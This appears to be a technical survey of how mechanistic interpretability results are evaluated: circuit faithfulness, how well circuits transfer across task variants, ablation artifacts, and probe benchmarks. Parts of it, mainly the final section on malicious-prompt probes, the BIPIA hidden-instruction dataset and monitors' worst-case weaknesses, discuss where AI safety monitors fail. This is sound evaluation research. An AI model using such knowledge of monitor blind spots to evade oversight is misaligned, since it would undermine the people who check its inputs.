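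Marks and his colleagues had earlier run a test of this kind with a method called SHIFT. They used a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and was trained on data in which profession and gender were correlated. By removing latents related to gender, they made the classifier rely on profession without any labelled data that separated the two. Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable in cases like this, where it is hard to collect data that isolates the unwanted pattern.

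*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* later reported that deleting gender-related words from the biographies in the same dataset also gives an unbiased probe, and that a similarly accurate probe doesn't need a language model. The post attributes this to the dataset being too easy and does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. Marks acknowledges that the finding makes him less confident that SHIFT will work on harder cases, but he still thinks the argument for it is sound. Another commenter doubts that such cases will arise often in practice, because a team that has the resources for a serious interpretability effort can usually put the same effort into collecting better data.

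## Whether an explanation found on some inputs holds on others

Researchers identify a circuit using one set of prompts, but other prompts may pose the same task in different words or with more names or objects to track. If the model uses different components for those prompts, the circuit does not explain its behaviour on them.

### How faithfulness is calculated

In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small should complete the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". The model gives every possible next token a logit, a raw score that it converts into a probability. The usual measure of performance, m, is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues found that m averaged 3.56 for the full model, and that their circuit of 26 attention heads alone kept 87% of it. Some heads in the circuit first detect a repeated name, others then turn attention away from it,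 and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

Later studies usually subtract a baseline too. Rai and colleagues use

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m(G) is the full model's score, and m(C) is the score when everything outside the circuit takes the value it has on a counterfactual prompt, such as the same sentence with a random new name for the person who gives the drink. The baseline m(∅) is the score when the circuit's components take their counterfactual values as well. If the full model scores 3.5, the baseline 0.5 and the circuit 2.9, faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8.

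The ratio can exceed 1 because some components make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found two heads that lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. A circuit without them might score 3.8 in this example, for a faithfulness of 1.1. The ratio falls below 0 when the circuit scores below the baseline, so a circuit that scores −0.1 has a faithfulness of −0.2. A value of 1.5 is no better than 0.5, because both are equally far from the full model's behaviour. Of the 817 faithfulness values that Rai and colleagues list, 125 lie outside the range from 0 to 1.

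Very large faithfulness values often come from a small denominator. If the full model and the baseline differ by only 0.05 on a prompt, a circuit that misses the full model's score by 0.2 has a faithfulness of 5 or −3. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found this pattern in GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement prompts. The worst ratios came mostly from prompts where the denominator was near zero, although the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. On one prompt, the faithfulness of a circuit with 31 connections was 0.27 away from the ideal value of 1, while that of a larger circuit was about 80 away.

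### From one version of a task to another

Wang and colleagues used their account of the circuit to construct prompts that should make the model err. Since the circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, they repeated both names by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

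The circuit therefore helped predict a failure on new inputs, but it doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour on them. When both names are repeated, the three steps leave no name to copy, yet the model still preferred the correct name 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues say their analysis does not cover this case.

Some researchers now routinely test whether circuits transfer to other inputs. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes a test of whether an indirect-object circuit still works when the context is two sentences long. *Certified Circuits* (2026) tests the original circuit on shifted data, and also searches for a new circuit on that data and compares its structure with the original's.

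Rai and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Seven are versions of the indirect-object task, with changes such as adding a third person or replacing a name with "Person X". Seventeen are entity-binding prompts, which list objects in labelled boxes and ask what one box contains. The rest are five kinds of addition problem and three kinds of repeating sequence.

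They found the circuits automatically. The method treats a model as a graph whose edges carry signals between components, with 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and roughly a million in each of the larger models. Replacing the edges one at a time would be slow, so the method estimates the importance of edge e from gradients:

score(e) = [a(x) − a(x′)] · (average gradient of m with respect to a)

Here, a is the signal on the edge, x is the prompt and x′ is its counterfactual. The average runs over points on a straight line between the two inputs. The researcher averages each edge's score over all the prompts and keeps the edges whose average scores are largest in absolute value. Rai and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges, whereas some benchmarks average faithfulness over several circuit sizes.

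For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to test it. They then compared variants that differ in one respect, such as word order or the number of objects. The shortfall when circuit i runs on variant j is

Δ = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

where f is faithfulness and Dⱼ is the test set for variant j. Both terms use the same prompts, so a variant that is simply harder to explain does not by itself count as a failure.

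Some shortfall could be due to chance, because 200 prompts are only a sample. To measure this, the team drew two random resamples of a variant's test set, computed the faithfulness of that variant's own circuit on each, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences as the variant's noise threshold. The median threshold across variants was 0.056. They counted a transfer as failed if its shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' thresholds.

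| Task | Pairs | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeating sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures were large. On Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the last-box circuit. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts, but the detailed results give 0.80.) The last-box circuit did transfer to questions about the first box. A one-way result like this could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap, so Rai and colleagues treat only the seven pairs with no transfer in either direction as their strongest evidence of different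 mechanisms. Three of the seven are the change from names to "Person X", which failed on every model.

The total in the bottom row mostly reflects entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. Both circuits transferred in 28% of the entity-binding pairs and in 43% of the others. All the pairs come from a handful of models and tasks, so they are far from 136 independent tests.

The noise threshold accounts for the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. That choice matters, because circuits found on separate halves of the same variant shared only 58% of their combined edges. Some of the seven double failures were also narrow. In one, the shortfall was 0.059 and the threshold was 0.053.

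The rule can also count a poor transfer as a success, because it never treats a score as too high. On Qwen, the circuit for eight boxes had a faithfulness of 1.98 on prompts with two boxes, compared with 1.11 for the native circuit. This counts as a successful transfer, although the circuit's effect on the answer was about twice the full model's. The count of 43 may therefore include circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour poorly.

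### Whether different prompts really use different circuits

The structure of the circuits only partly supports the transfer results. The median overlap between two circuits was 45% when neither transferred, 55% when only one did and 54% when both did. For comparison, the overlap was 58% for circuits found on two halves of the same data, and would be 2.6% for random circuits of this size. Since 55% is close to both 54% and 58%, circuits that transfer in only one direction do not seem to differ clearly in structure.

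Wu and colleagues found sharper differences by identifying a separate circuit for each prompt, using a variant of the same method. GPT-2 small and another small model, Pythia-160M, tended to use different circuits for prompts from different templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them.

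They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence, since many phrasings can share a circuit. In the agreement example, two groups covered all the templates tested. But nobody has a principled way to tell in advance which group a new phrasing belongs to, and a mistake can reverse the intended effect of an intervention. When Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, the model became more likely to use singular ones.

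Measured overlap also depends on arbitrary choices. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from two versions of a model trained to write steps of formal proofs. The top attention heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but much less with random tie-breaking. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, overlap was low and sometimes close to a random baseline. A failure to transfer is therefore better evidence than low overlap, because it shows a difference in what the circuits can do.

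### One faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms

Researchers often try to avoid these problems by including several phrasings in the data they use to find a circuit. This can raise faithfulness on every phrasing without identifying one mechanism that they all share. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing two unrelated tasks in equal parts. The table gives faithfulness on Llama for addition and entity binding.

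| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. This can happen because the important edges for each task survive when the edge scores are averaged. An edge that scores 0.8 on addition and 0 on entity binding averages 0.4, which is far above an edge that scores 0.01 on both. The mixed circuit also has plenty of room for both sets of edges, since 5% of a million edges is 50,000.

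The mixed circuit's edges fit this explanation, since 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its two high scores could easily mistake it for one general mechanism.

Mixing two tasks does not always produce a circuit that works on both. With a cruder way of scoring edges, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding had a faithfulness of 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. With the main scoring method, every mixed circuit had a faithfulness of at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. The mixed circuit also worked on both tasks in the one pair where the team measured each edge's effect directly, on GPT-2 small.

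As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before looking for circuits. For each prompt, they list the edges that account for 99% of the total attribution score. They compress each list to 20 numbers, cluster the prompts by similarity, and use the unchanged search method to find a separate circuit for each cluster.

The clustering separated unrelated tasks perfectly in all three mixtures tested. On the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit had transferred, it put all of the indirect-object prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts in clusters dominated by one variant. The resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants in four of these pairs, and more weakly in a fifth. Random groups of prompts produced a visible boundary in two of the seven pairs.

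For the other 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently reveal more structure than random grouping. The team had told the algorithm how many variants to expect, which a researcher with an unfamiliar dataset would not know. So far, the method mainly recovers differences that were already obvious from transfer tests. It also does not yet include a way to assign a new prompt to a cluster, which is needed to predict behaviour on new data.

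### Simplified models that match only on familiar data

Researchers had seen a similar problem in another kind of explanation, where they simplify what a component computes instead of removing it, then study the simpler version. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such a version still behaves like the original on new kinds of input.

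They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The models were perfect on familiar bracket structures, almost perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting.

The team then simplified the attention head in the second layer. An attention head chooses which earlier tokens to read by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position. The team derived two simplifications from 1,000 training sequences. One kept only the few directions along which the query and key vectors varied most, and the other replaced each vector with the nearest of a small set of typical vectors. A third simplification, which needed no data, made the head read only the token it attended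 to most.

With just four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures. On new structures, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises. The third simplification matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so it would have made the original look more reliable than it was.

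The team found a similar gap in four-layer models trained only on Java to predict the next character of code. The simplified versions matched these models less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names, which require precise use of earlier text, than for spaces and keywords. Simplifying one attention head that copies repeated words left 75% of those predictions unchanged in Java but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. Deeper nesting within Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because other clues in real code also indicate which bracket comes next.

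Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes. The data used to build the simplification may lack features that matter elsewhere, such as very deep nesting, and more varied data could then help. The simplification can also lose a feature that is in the data because that feature accounts for little of the variation. The simplified bracket model seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and to lose the finer detail needed for unfamiliar strings. The second cause could also explain why SAE reconstructions barely lowered the performance of Smith and colleagues' harmful-intent probe on familiar prompts but lowered it much more on new ones.

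### Predicting behaviour without explaining its cause

These studies test whether an explanation still holds on new inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether a model's internals on familiar inputs can be used to predict its behavior on unfamiliar ones.

They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. The training data fitted two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. "(())" is true under both rules and "(()))" is false under both. They left strings on which the rules disagree, such as "))((", out of the training data and used them for the out-of-distribution test.

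Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the familiar kind, but the models differed widely on the new ones. Some followed the counting rule, others came close to the nesting rule, and many three-layer models fell in between. Eighteen one-layer models used a third rule, judging the new strings by their first bracket alone. They cannot have used this rule on familiar data, where it would mislabel half of the false strings. Li and colleagues suspect the rule was left over from an early stage of training.

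To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at attention from the end of each familiar string. A position violates the nesting rule if more brackets have closed than opened by that point, as at the third bracket of "())(". The team calls a head hierarchical if its attention cleanly separates violating positions from the rest in at least 80% of the strings that contain both.

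Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head got most of the new strings right by the nesting rule. Of the models that did so, 68% had such a head. Two-layer models usually leaned towards nesting anyway, which makes the 96% figure easier to reach. The team therefore also compared predictions from the heads with predictions based only on the training settings, such as the number of layers.

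| Basis for the prediction | AUROC on random held-out models | AUROC on models with unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On a random split, the training settings gave the best prediction, so there was no need to look inside the models. On models with settings absent from the training set, the training settings predicted little better than chance, while the internal patterns were still informative. Leave-one-dataset-out tests point to the same lesson, though they hold out prompts rather than whole models. The heads' score also fell, from 0.85 to 0.73, perhaps partly because the random split included one-layer models, which never learned nesting or developed such heads.

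A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules produce different questions from a sentence like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Of the 59 models with an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary, 76% followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. The published precision and recall imply that about 67% of all 79 models did, so knowing whether a model had such a head only modestly improved predictions of which rule it would follow.

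Li and colleagues then tested whether the hierarchical heads in the bracket models caused the behaviour they predicted, by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. On the new strings, some heads always attended to violations, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation. Other heads, called sign-matching heads, attended to violations only if the string's last position was itself a violation, and otherwise attended to the remaining positions. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more closely after the ablation, so the heads had been interfering with the rule even though their presence predicted it. Ablating one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

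This result is hard to combine with the prediction result because the prediction used heads classified by their behaviour on familiar strings, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads in that group switched to attending to violations on the new strings. When the team grouped models by the familiar-string classification instead, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types of head. The clearest evidence that a pattern can oppose the rule it predicts therefore comes from heads identified on the new data. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads barely changed behaviour.

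Ablating components on familiar data was also a poor guide to their importance on new strings. It lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and the size of the effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on new strings. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues had found such backups in GPT-2 small, where the circuit lost only 5% of its logit difference after they removed all the main name-copying heads. A component that looks unimportant in an ordinary ablation test may therefore matter on other inputs.

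Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour on unseen data is worthwhile even without a causal explanation. They compare it to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance by correlation. This is reasonable if the aim is to decide whether to trust a model on new inputs. But a correlation across models may hold only for models trained in a similar way. Checking the correlation required hundreds of comparable models whose behaviour on the new data was already known, and developers of a large model usually have only a few. Causal evidence may also give better predictions in some settings. Li and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that causally relevant features predicted a language model's errors on new data better than other features.

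Changing a model's behaviour requires knowing what causes it. An engineer who saw that sign-matching heads predict the nesting rule might disable them to make the model follow the rule less closely, but this would probably make the model follow it more closely.

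## When the test itself moves the model off its usual data

A faithfulness test replaces every signal outside a circuit, so the components inside it can receive combinations of inputs that never occur in normal use. If the output changes, the replaced signals may have mattered for the task, or the model may be behaving erratically because its activations are unusual. The same ambiguity arises when researchers delete words or pixels to find out which ones a model relied on, and much of the early work on the problem was about such deletions.

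### Deleting pixels and retraining

An attribution method scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by its importance to the model's output. One way to test the scores is to delete the top-scoring parts and see how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that this test can be misleading. They took an image classifier with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained the same kind of network from scratch on images altered in this way, and it reached 63.53%. Missing information can therefore explain only about 13 of the 76 lost points, and the rest came from showing the classifier images unlike any it had trained on.

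The paper's remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest from both the training and test images, trains a new model and measures its accuracy. If the method ranks pixels well, accuracy should fall sharply. The paper tests this on a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, ranked in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even while only uninformative features were being removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

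On three image datasets, three popular attribution methods did worse under ROAR than deleting pixels at random, although they had appeared to work when the model was not retrained. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine scores from several noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five models on each. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR only on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, because every method and every deletion level needs its own training run. A more basic objection, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that ROAR tests a retrained model rather than the one the attribution method was explaining. If two pixels carry the same information and the original model uses only one, a correct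 explanation will mark that one, but a retrained model can learn to use the other and lose no accuracy.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo found that blurring an attribution map usually improves its ROAR score. Blurring uses no knowledge of the model, so it cannot make the map more informative about the model. Yet it lowered the retrained model's accuracy, which ROAR counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons using ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce such problems.

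The likely cause is that neighbouring pixels are redundant. A model retrained on bird photographs reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was deleted, but only 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was deleted. Neither deletion depends on the model. The gap casts some doubt on the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which tended to remove whole objects, as Hooker and colleagues noticed. It does not readily explain why the three popular methods did worse than deleting random pixels, which is about as scattered as a deletion can be.

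Song and colleagues also give a two-pixel example in which the label always equals the first pixel. A map that correctly marks the pixel a model relies on will sometimes mark the second, and deleting that pixel leaves the label easy to predict. A map that always marks the first pixel scores better, even though it carries no information about the model. ROAR can therefore give a method a high score for finding what predicts the label in the data, whether or not the model uses it.

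### Training the model on incomplete inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to deletion tests because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. On inputs unlike its training data, the model's response also depends on chance factors such as its random initial weights. They find the usual objection, that it is unclear what lowered the model's confidence, too weak, because for one particular trained model the cause is clearly the replacement of the features.

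Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher tests a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. Every test then compares the model's prediction for the word with its prediction for the mask. The mask never appeared in the classifier's training data, so its prediction for the mask is largely arbitrary, and so is the word's measured importance.

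Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove words by deleting the same random words with each and measuring how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or stopped the model from attending to the deleted words. On one sentiment dataset, replacing a word's vector with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than using the mask token.

Their main remedy was to train the model on incomplete inputs from the start. For each training example, they added a copy with the same label and a random 50–95% of the words removed. This lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets and raised accuracy on incomplete text by up to 22.9 points.

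Training on incomplete inputs also changed which explanations scored best. Sufficiency, a common score, measures how much confidence a model loses when it sees only the words marked as important, so lower is better. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the attribution method Anchors scored better than LIME, another such method, on ordinary models, at 11.9 against 20.0 points. On models trained with incomplete inputs, LIME scored better, at 27.1 against 31.0. Some of this change could reflect a real difference in what the models rely on, since they were trained differently.

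Unlike ROAR, this approach tests the same model it explains. But researchers have to adopt it before training, so it is little use for studying a finished model. Hase and colleagues also cannot guarantee that it removes all the influence of the random starting weights.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Retraining is an even worse fit for circuits, because it would change the components the circuit is supposed to describe. Circuit researchers instead look for replacement signals that disturb the rest of the model as little as possible.

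Suppose a component outputs either 4 or 6, depending on the prompt. Zero ablation gives later components a 0, which they never normally receive. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model. Mean ablation supplies 5, which is closer but also never occurs. Resampling supplies a 4 or a 6 from another prompt, which keeps each signal closest to normal. The combination can still be abnormal, because components inside the circuit respond to one prompt while the signals around them come from another.

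The choice of ablation method can make a large difference. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), zeroing 71–95% of the connections reduced accuracy to under 0.4% in models with at least 410 million parameters, while circuits kept 14–68% under mean ablation. The choice also affected a finding about specialisation. Under resampling, circuits did slightly better on the group of inputs used to find them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling, but in none under mean ablation.

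Resampling keeps activations close to normal, but it can miss components that the task depends on. If a component has the same activation on the original prompt and its paired replacement, resampling changes nothing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) therefore favours mean ablation, which gave much more complete circuits, while acknowledging that mean ablation can push a model out of distribution and remove variation the model needs.

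Another option, optimal ablation, replaces each component with a learned constant that keeps the output as close as possible to the full model's. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that a circuit can achieve this closeness without making the same mistakes as the model. One circuit for the indirect-object task reproduced only 14.2% of the model's errors. Adding 63 components at particular word positions raised this to 75.1%.

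Researchers can also check whether an intervention has produced abnormal activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such activations across a wide range of methods and distinguished harmless cases from "pernicious" ones, where the abnormal activation makes the model compute in a way it normally would not. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, turns this into an automatic check. It measures an activation's distance D from the normal average μ, scaled by the usual covariance Σ:

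D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

The library flags any activation a with D above 2, and labels it pernicious if the intervention's effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output. Taken literally, a threshold of 2 is far too low for long vectors, since normal activations with 768 dimensions typically have a D of about √768, or 28. The 10% criterion is also weak, because replacing a component that really matters should have a large effect too.

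Testing such detectors requires cases where the right answer is known. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates these cases by giving a pretrained model extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. An intervention that changes the output through one of these pathways has exposed something the model does not use on those prompts.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

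An ablation that distorts every circuit's score equally would still rank circuits correctly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the distortion is equal across circuits. They used four tasks with published circuits in pretrained language models, and ten small models with mechanisms known by construction, taken from the InterpBench benchmark.

The team made its own candidate circuits so that it could separate scoring circuits from searching for them. For each task, it took the known circuit and replaced some of its components with an equal number from outside, which kept the size the same. It replaced between one component and 75% of the circuit, and made up to 30 random versions at each level.

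Each circuit S received two scores. The first, validation faithfulness F, compares the circuit's output probabilities with the full model's on 100 prompts:

F(S) = −average of KL(p_model ‖ p_circuit)

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows the more they differ, so a higher F is better. The second score, Q, is the share of the circuit's answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's, including its mistakes. On the Greater-Than task, where the model must complete a year so that it is later than one already given, Q is instead the share of valid completions. The team measured F under all three kinds of ablation but Q only under resampling.

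A pair of circuits B and W is misranked if B behaves better on new prompts (Q(B) > Q(W)) but W has higher faithfulness (F(W) > F(B)). The table shows how often pairs of edited circuits were misranked.

| Task | F under resampling | F under mean ablation | F under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring completion | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
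| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Ten InterpBench tasks (range) | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

On Greater-Than, zero ablation was no better than a coin flip, which would misrank about half of the pairs. Its mistakes were also serious, because the circuit it preferred scored on average 25.5 points lower on Q than the other circuit. Mean ablation was not always safer than zero ablation, as results on the indirect-object task show.

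The errors under resampling were mostly small. Across the four language-model tasks, the median loss was one percentage point, or about three answers in 300, since the team tested each prompt with three replacement prompts. Sampling noise can easily reverse such close pairs. F and Q also measure different things. If the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45, a circuit that gives them 0.48 and 0.52 has a KL divergence of only 0.01 but the wrong answer, while one that gives them 0.70 and 0.30 has a divergence of 0.05 and the right answer. Noise and near-ties cannot explain all the misrankings, though, because 333 of the 2,879 involved a loss of at least five points.

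A more important limit on the comparison between columns is that Q itself comes from a resampling test, so it naturally agrees best with faithfulness under resampling. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero ablation and resampling rate different circuits as good, but not which method is right. Geng and colleagues note that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism. In support of Q, they report that the known InterpBench circuits scored 97–100% and that scores generally fell as they replaced more of a circuit. However, the published docstring circuit scored only 34%.

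Misranking was more common among circuits found by search algorithms. The team ran four algorithms 30 times on each task. On the language-model tasks, faithfulness under resampling ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the algorithm. These circuits were closer in quality than the edited ones, so the median loss was smaller, at 0.67 points. Switching to another measure barely helped. Across all four algorithms, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs and the logit difference 16.4%.

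To find the cause, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error had appeared on both sets of prompts. They restored some of the signals outside the circuits to the values that the full model computes for the same prompt, then checked whether the better circuit scored higher on faithfulness. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections, ranging in size from 80% of the eligible groups of signals down to 5%. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both the validation and held-out prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically the signals entering a single component.

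This is good evidence that the altered surroundings contribute to misranking, including under resampling, where 49 of 50 cases reversed. But with up to 50 attempts per pair, some close rankings would probably reverse by chance. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often it reverses a correct ranking. Restored signals can also supply information that the circuit could not have computed, so the team uses restoration to diagnose the problem and does not propose it as a new score.

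### Several tests in place of one score

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) respond by reporting several scores separately. Their toolkit, CircuitKIT, runs six tests.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | Behaviour kept when signals outside the circuit come from a contrasting prompt |
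| Ablation | Behaviour kept when zeros or averages replace those signals |
| Stability | Agreement between circuits found on different samples of the data |
| Robustness | Change in the patching score after rewording or otherwise altering the prompts |
| Baselines | Advantage over random circuits, or those with the largest weights, of the same size |
| Generalization | Performance on a related task |

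An optional seventh test repeats the search for a circuit and checks whether changes to the model based on each version have consistent effects.

The first two tests, patching and zero ablation, often disagree. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the search method EAP-GP found a circuit that scored 1.00 on patching and 0.22 under zero ablation. The circuit from another method, CD-T, scored 0.89 and 1.00, so the tests rank the two methods in opposite orders. None of the 15 highest-scoring components in CD-T's circuit was among the attention heads in the published circuit. Across six models and two tasks, patching scores were all at least 0.91, while ablation scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00.

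Patching and zero ablation scores differed most for a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which scored 0.85 under patching and −2.61 under zero ablation. With everything else set to zero, the circuit was less inclined to refuse harmful requests than the full model was to refuse harmless ones. A score limited to between 0 and 1 would have hidden this reversal.

The high patching scores are less impressive than they look, because these circuits kept about 70% of the model's components. The indirect-object circuit in Gemma-2-2B had a perfect patching score, but in the baseline test it did only 1.2 times as well as a random circuit of the same size.

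Several scores are harder to misread than one, but they don't confirm a result independently. Most of CircuitKIT's tests replace signals outside the circuit, so the same distortion can affect all of those tests. Geng and colleagues compared circuits that search algorithms found on the four language-model tasks, and in 1,354 comparisons three different faithfulness measures all ranked the worse circuit higher.

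Which test to trust may also depend on how the circuit will be used. Seth and colleagues used circuits to decide which parts of a model to store at higher precision when compressing it. Across nine ways of choosing the parts, the ablation score predicted how much accuracy the model kept (correlation 0.73), but the patching score did not (0.23). When they instead deleted the lowest-ranked parts of a Llama model, higher patching scores went with worse accuracy on a reading-comprehension task (−0.78 across ten methods). This correlation is for one model and one task, and it changed sign on others, so they recommend measuring the effect of each intervention directly.

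## Combining scores across tasks

Comparisons of methods usually cover many datasets, and the way researchers combine the results into one number can change which method wins. Fomin compared probes on raw activations with probes on SAE latents in a leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, which tests each probe on a dataset absent from its training data. In the results for 17 datasets on Llama-3.1-8B, the winner depends on how the scores are summarized. All rows but the last use accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

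| Summary | Question it answers | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over datasets | How accurate is the probe on a random dataset from this collection? | 80.6% | 76.4% |
| Mean over prompts | How accurate is it on a random prompt from the merged collection? | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Median | What accuracy does it reach on at least half of the datasets? | 79.4% | 80.7% |
| Worst case | How badly does it do on its hardest dataset? | 42.8% | 26.1% |
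| Count of wins | On how many datasets does it beat the other probe? | 8 | 9 |
| Pooled AUROC | How often does a malicious prompt from any dataset score above a benign prompt from any dataset? | 0.912 | 0.838 |

The SAE probe beat the raw probe on nine datasets by an average of 2.2 points and lost on eight by an average of 11.3. The largest loss was 37 points on BIPIA, a set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. A count of wins doesn't reflect these margins. The median doesn't depend on how bad the worst results are, so the SAE probe's accuracy on BIPIA could fall from 26% to zero without changing its median. BIPIA is also the largest dataset and accounts for about 70% of the raw probe's lead in the mean over prompts.

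The order isn't the same for every model either. On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe had the higher mean over prompts, at 76.2% against 68.3%.

For a security monitor, the worst-case score deserves more attention than it usually gets, because attackers can choose the kind of attack that the probe handles worst. But this score tends to fall as researchers add datasets, and it is noisy when the hardest dataset is small. Counts of wins are most misleading when the margins are uneven, which is one reason to prefer a measure that records the change in AUROC, such as Kantamneni and colleagues' quiver-of-arrows test.

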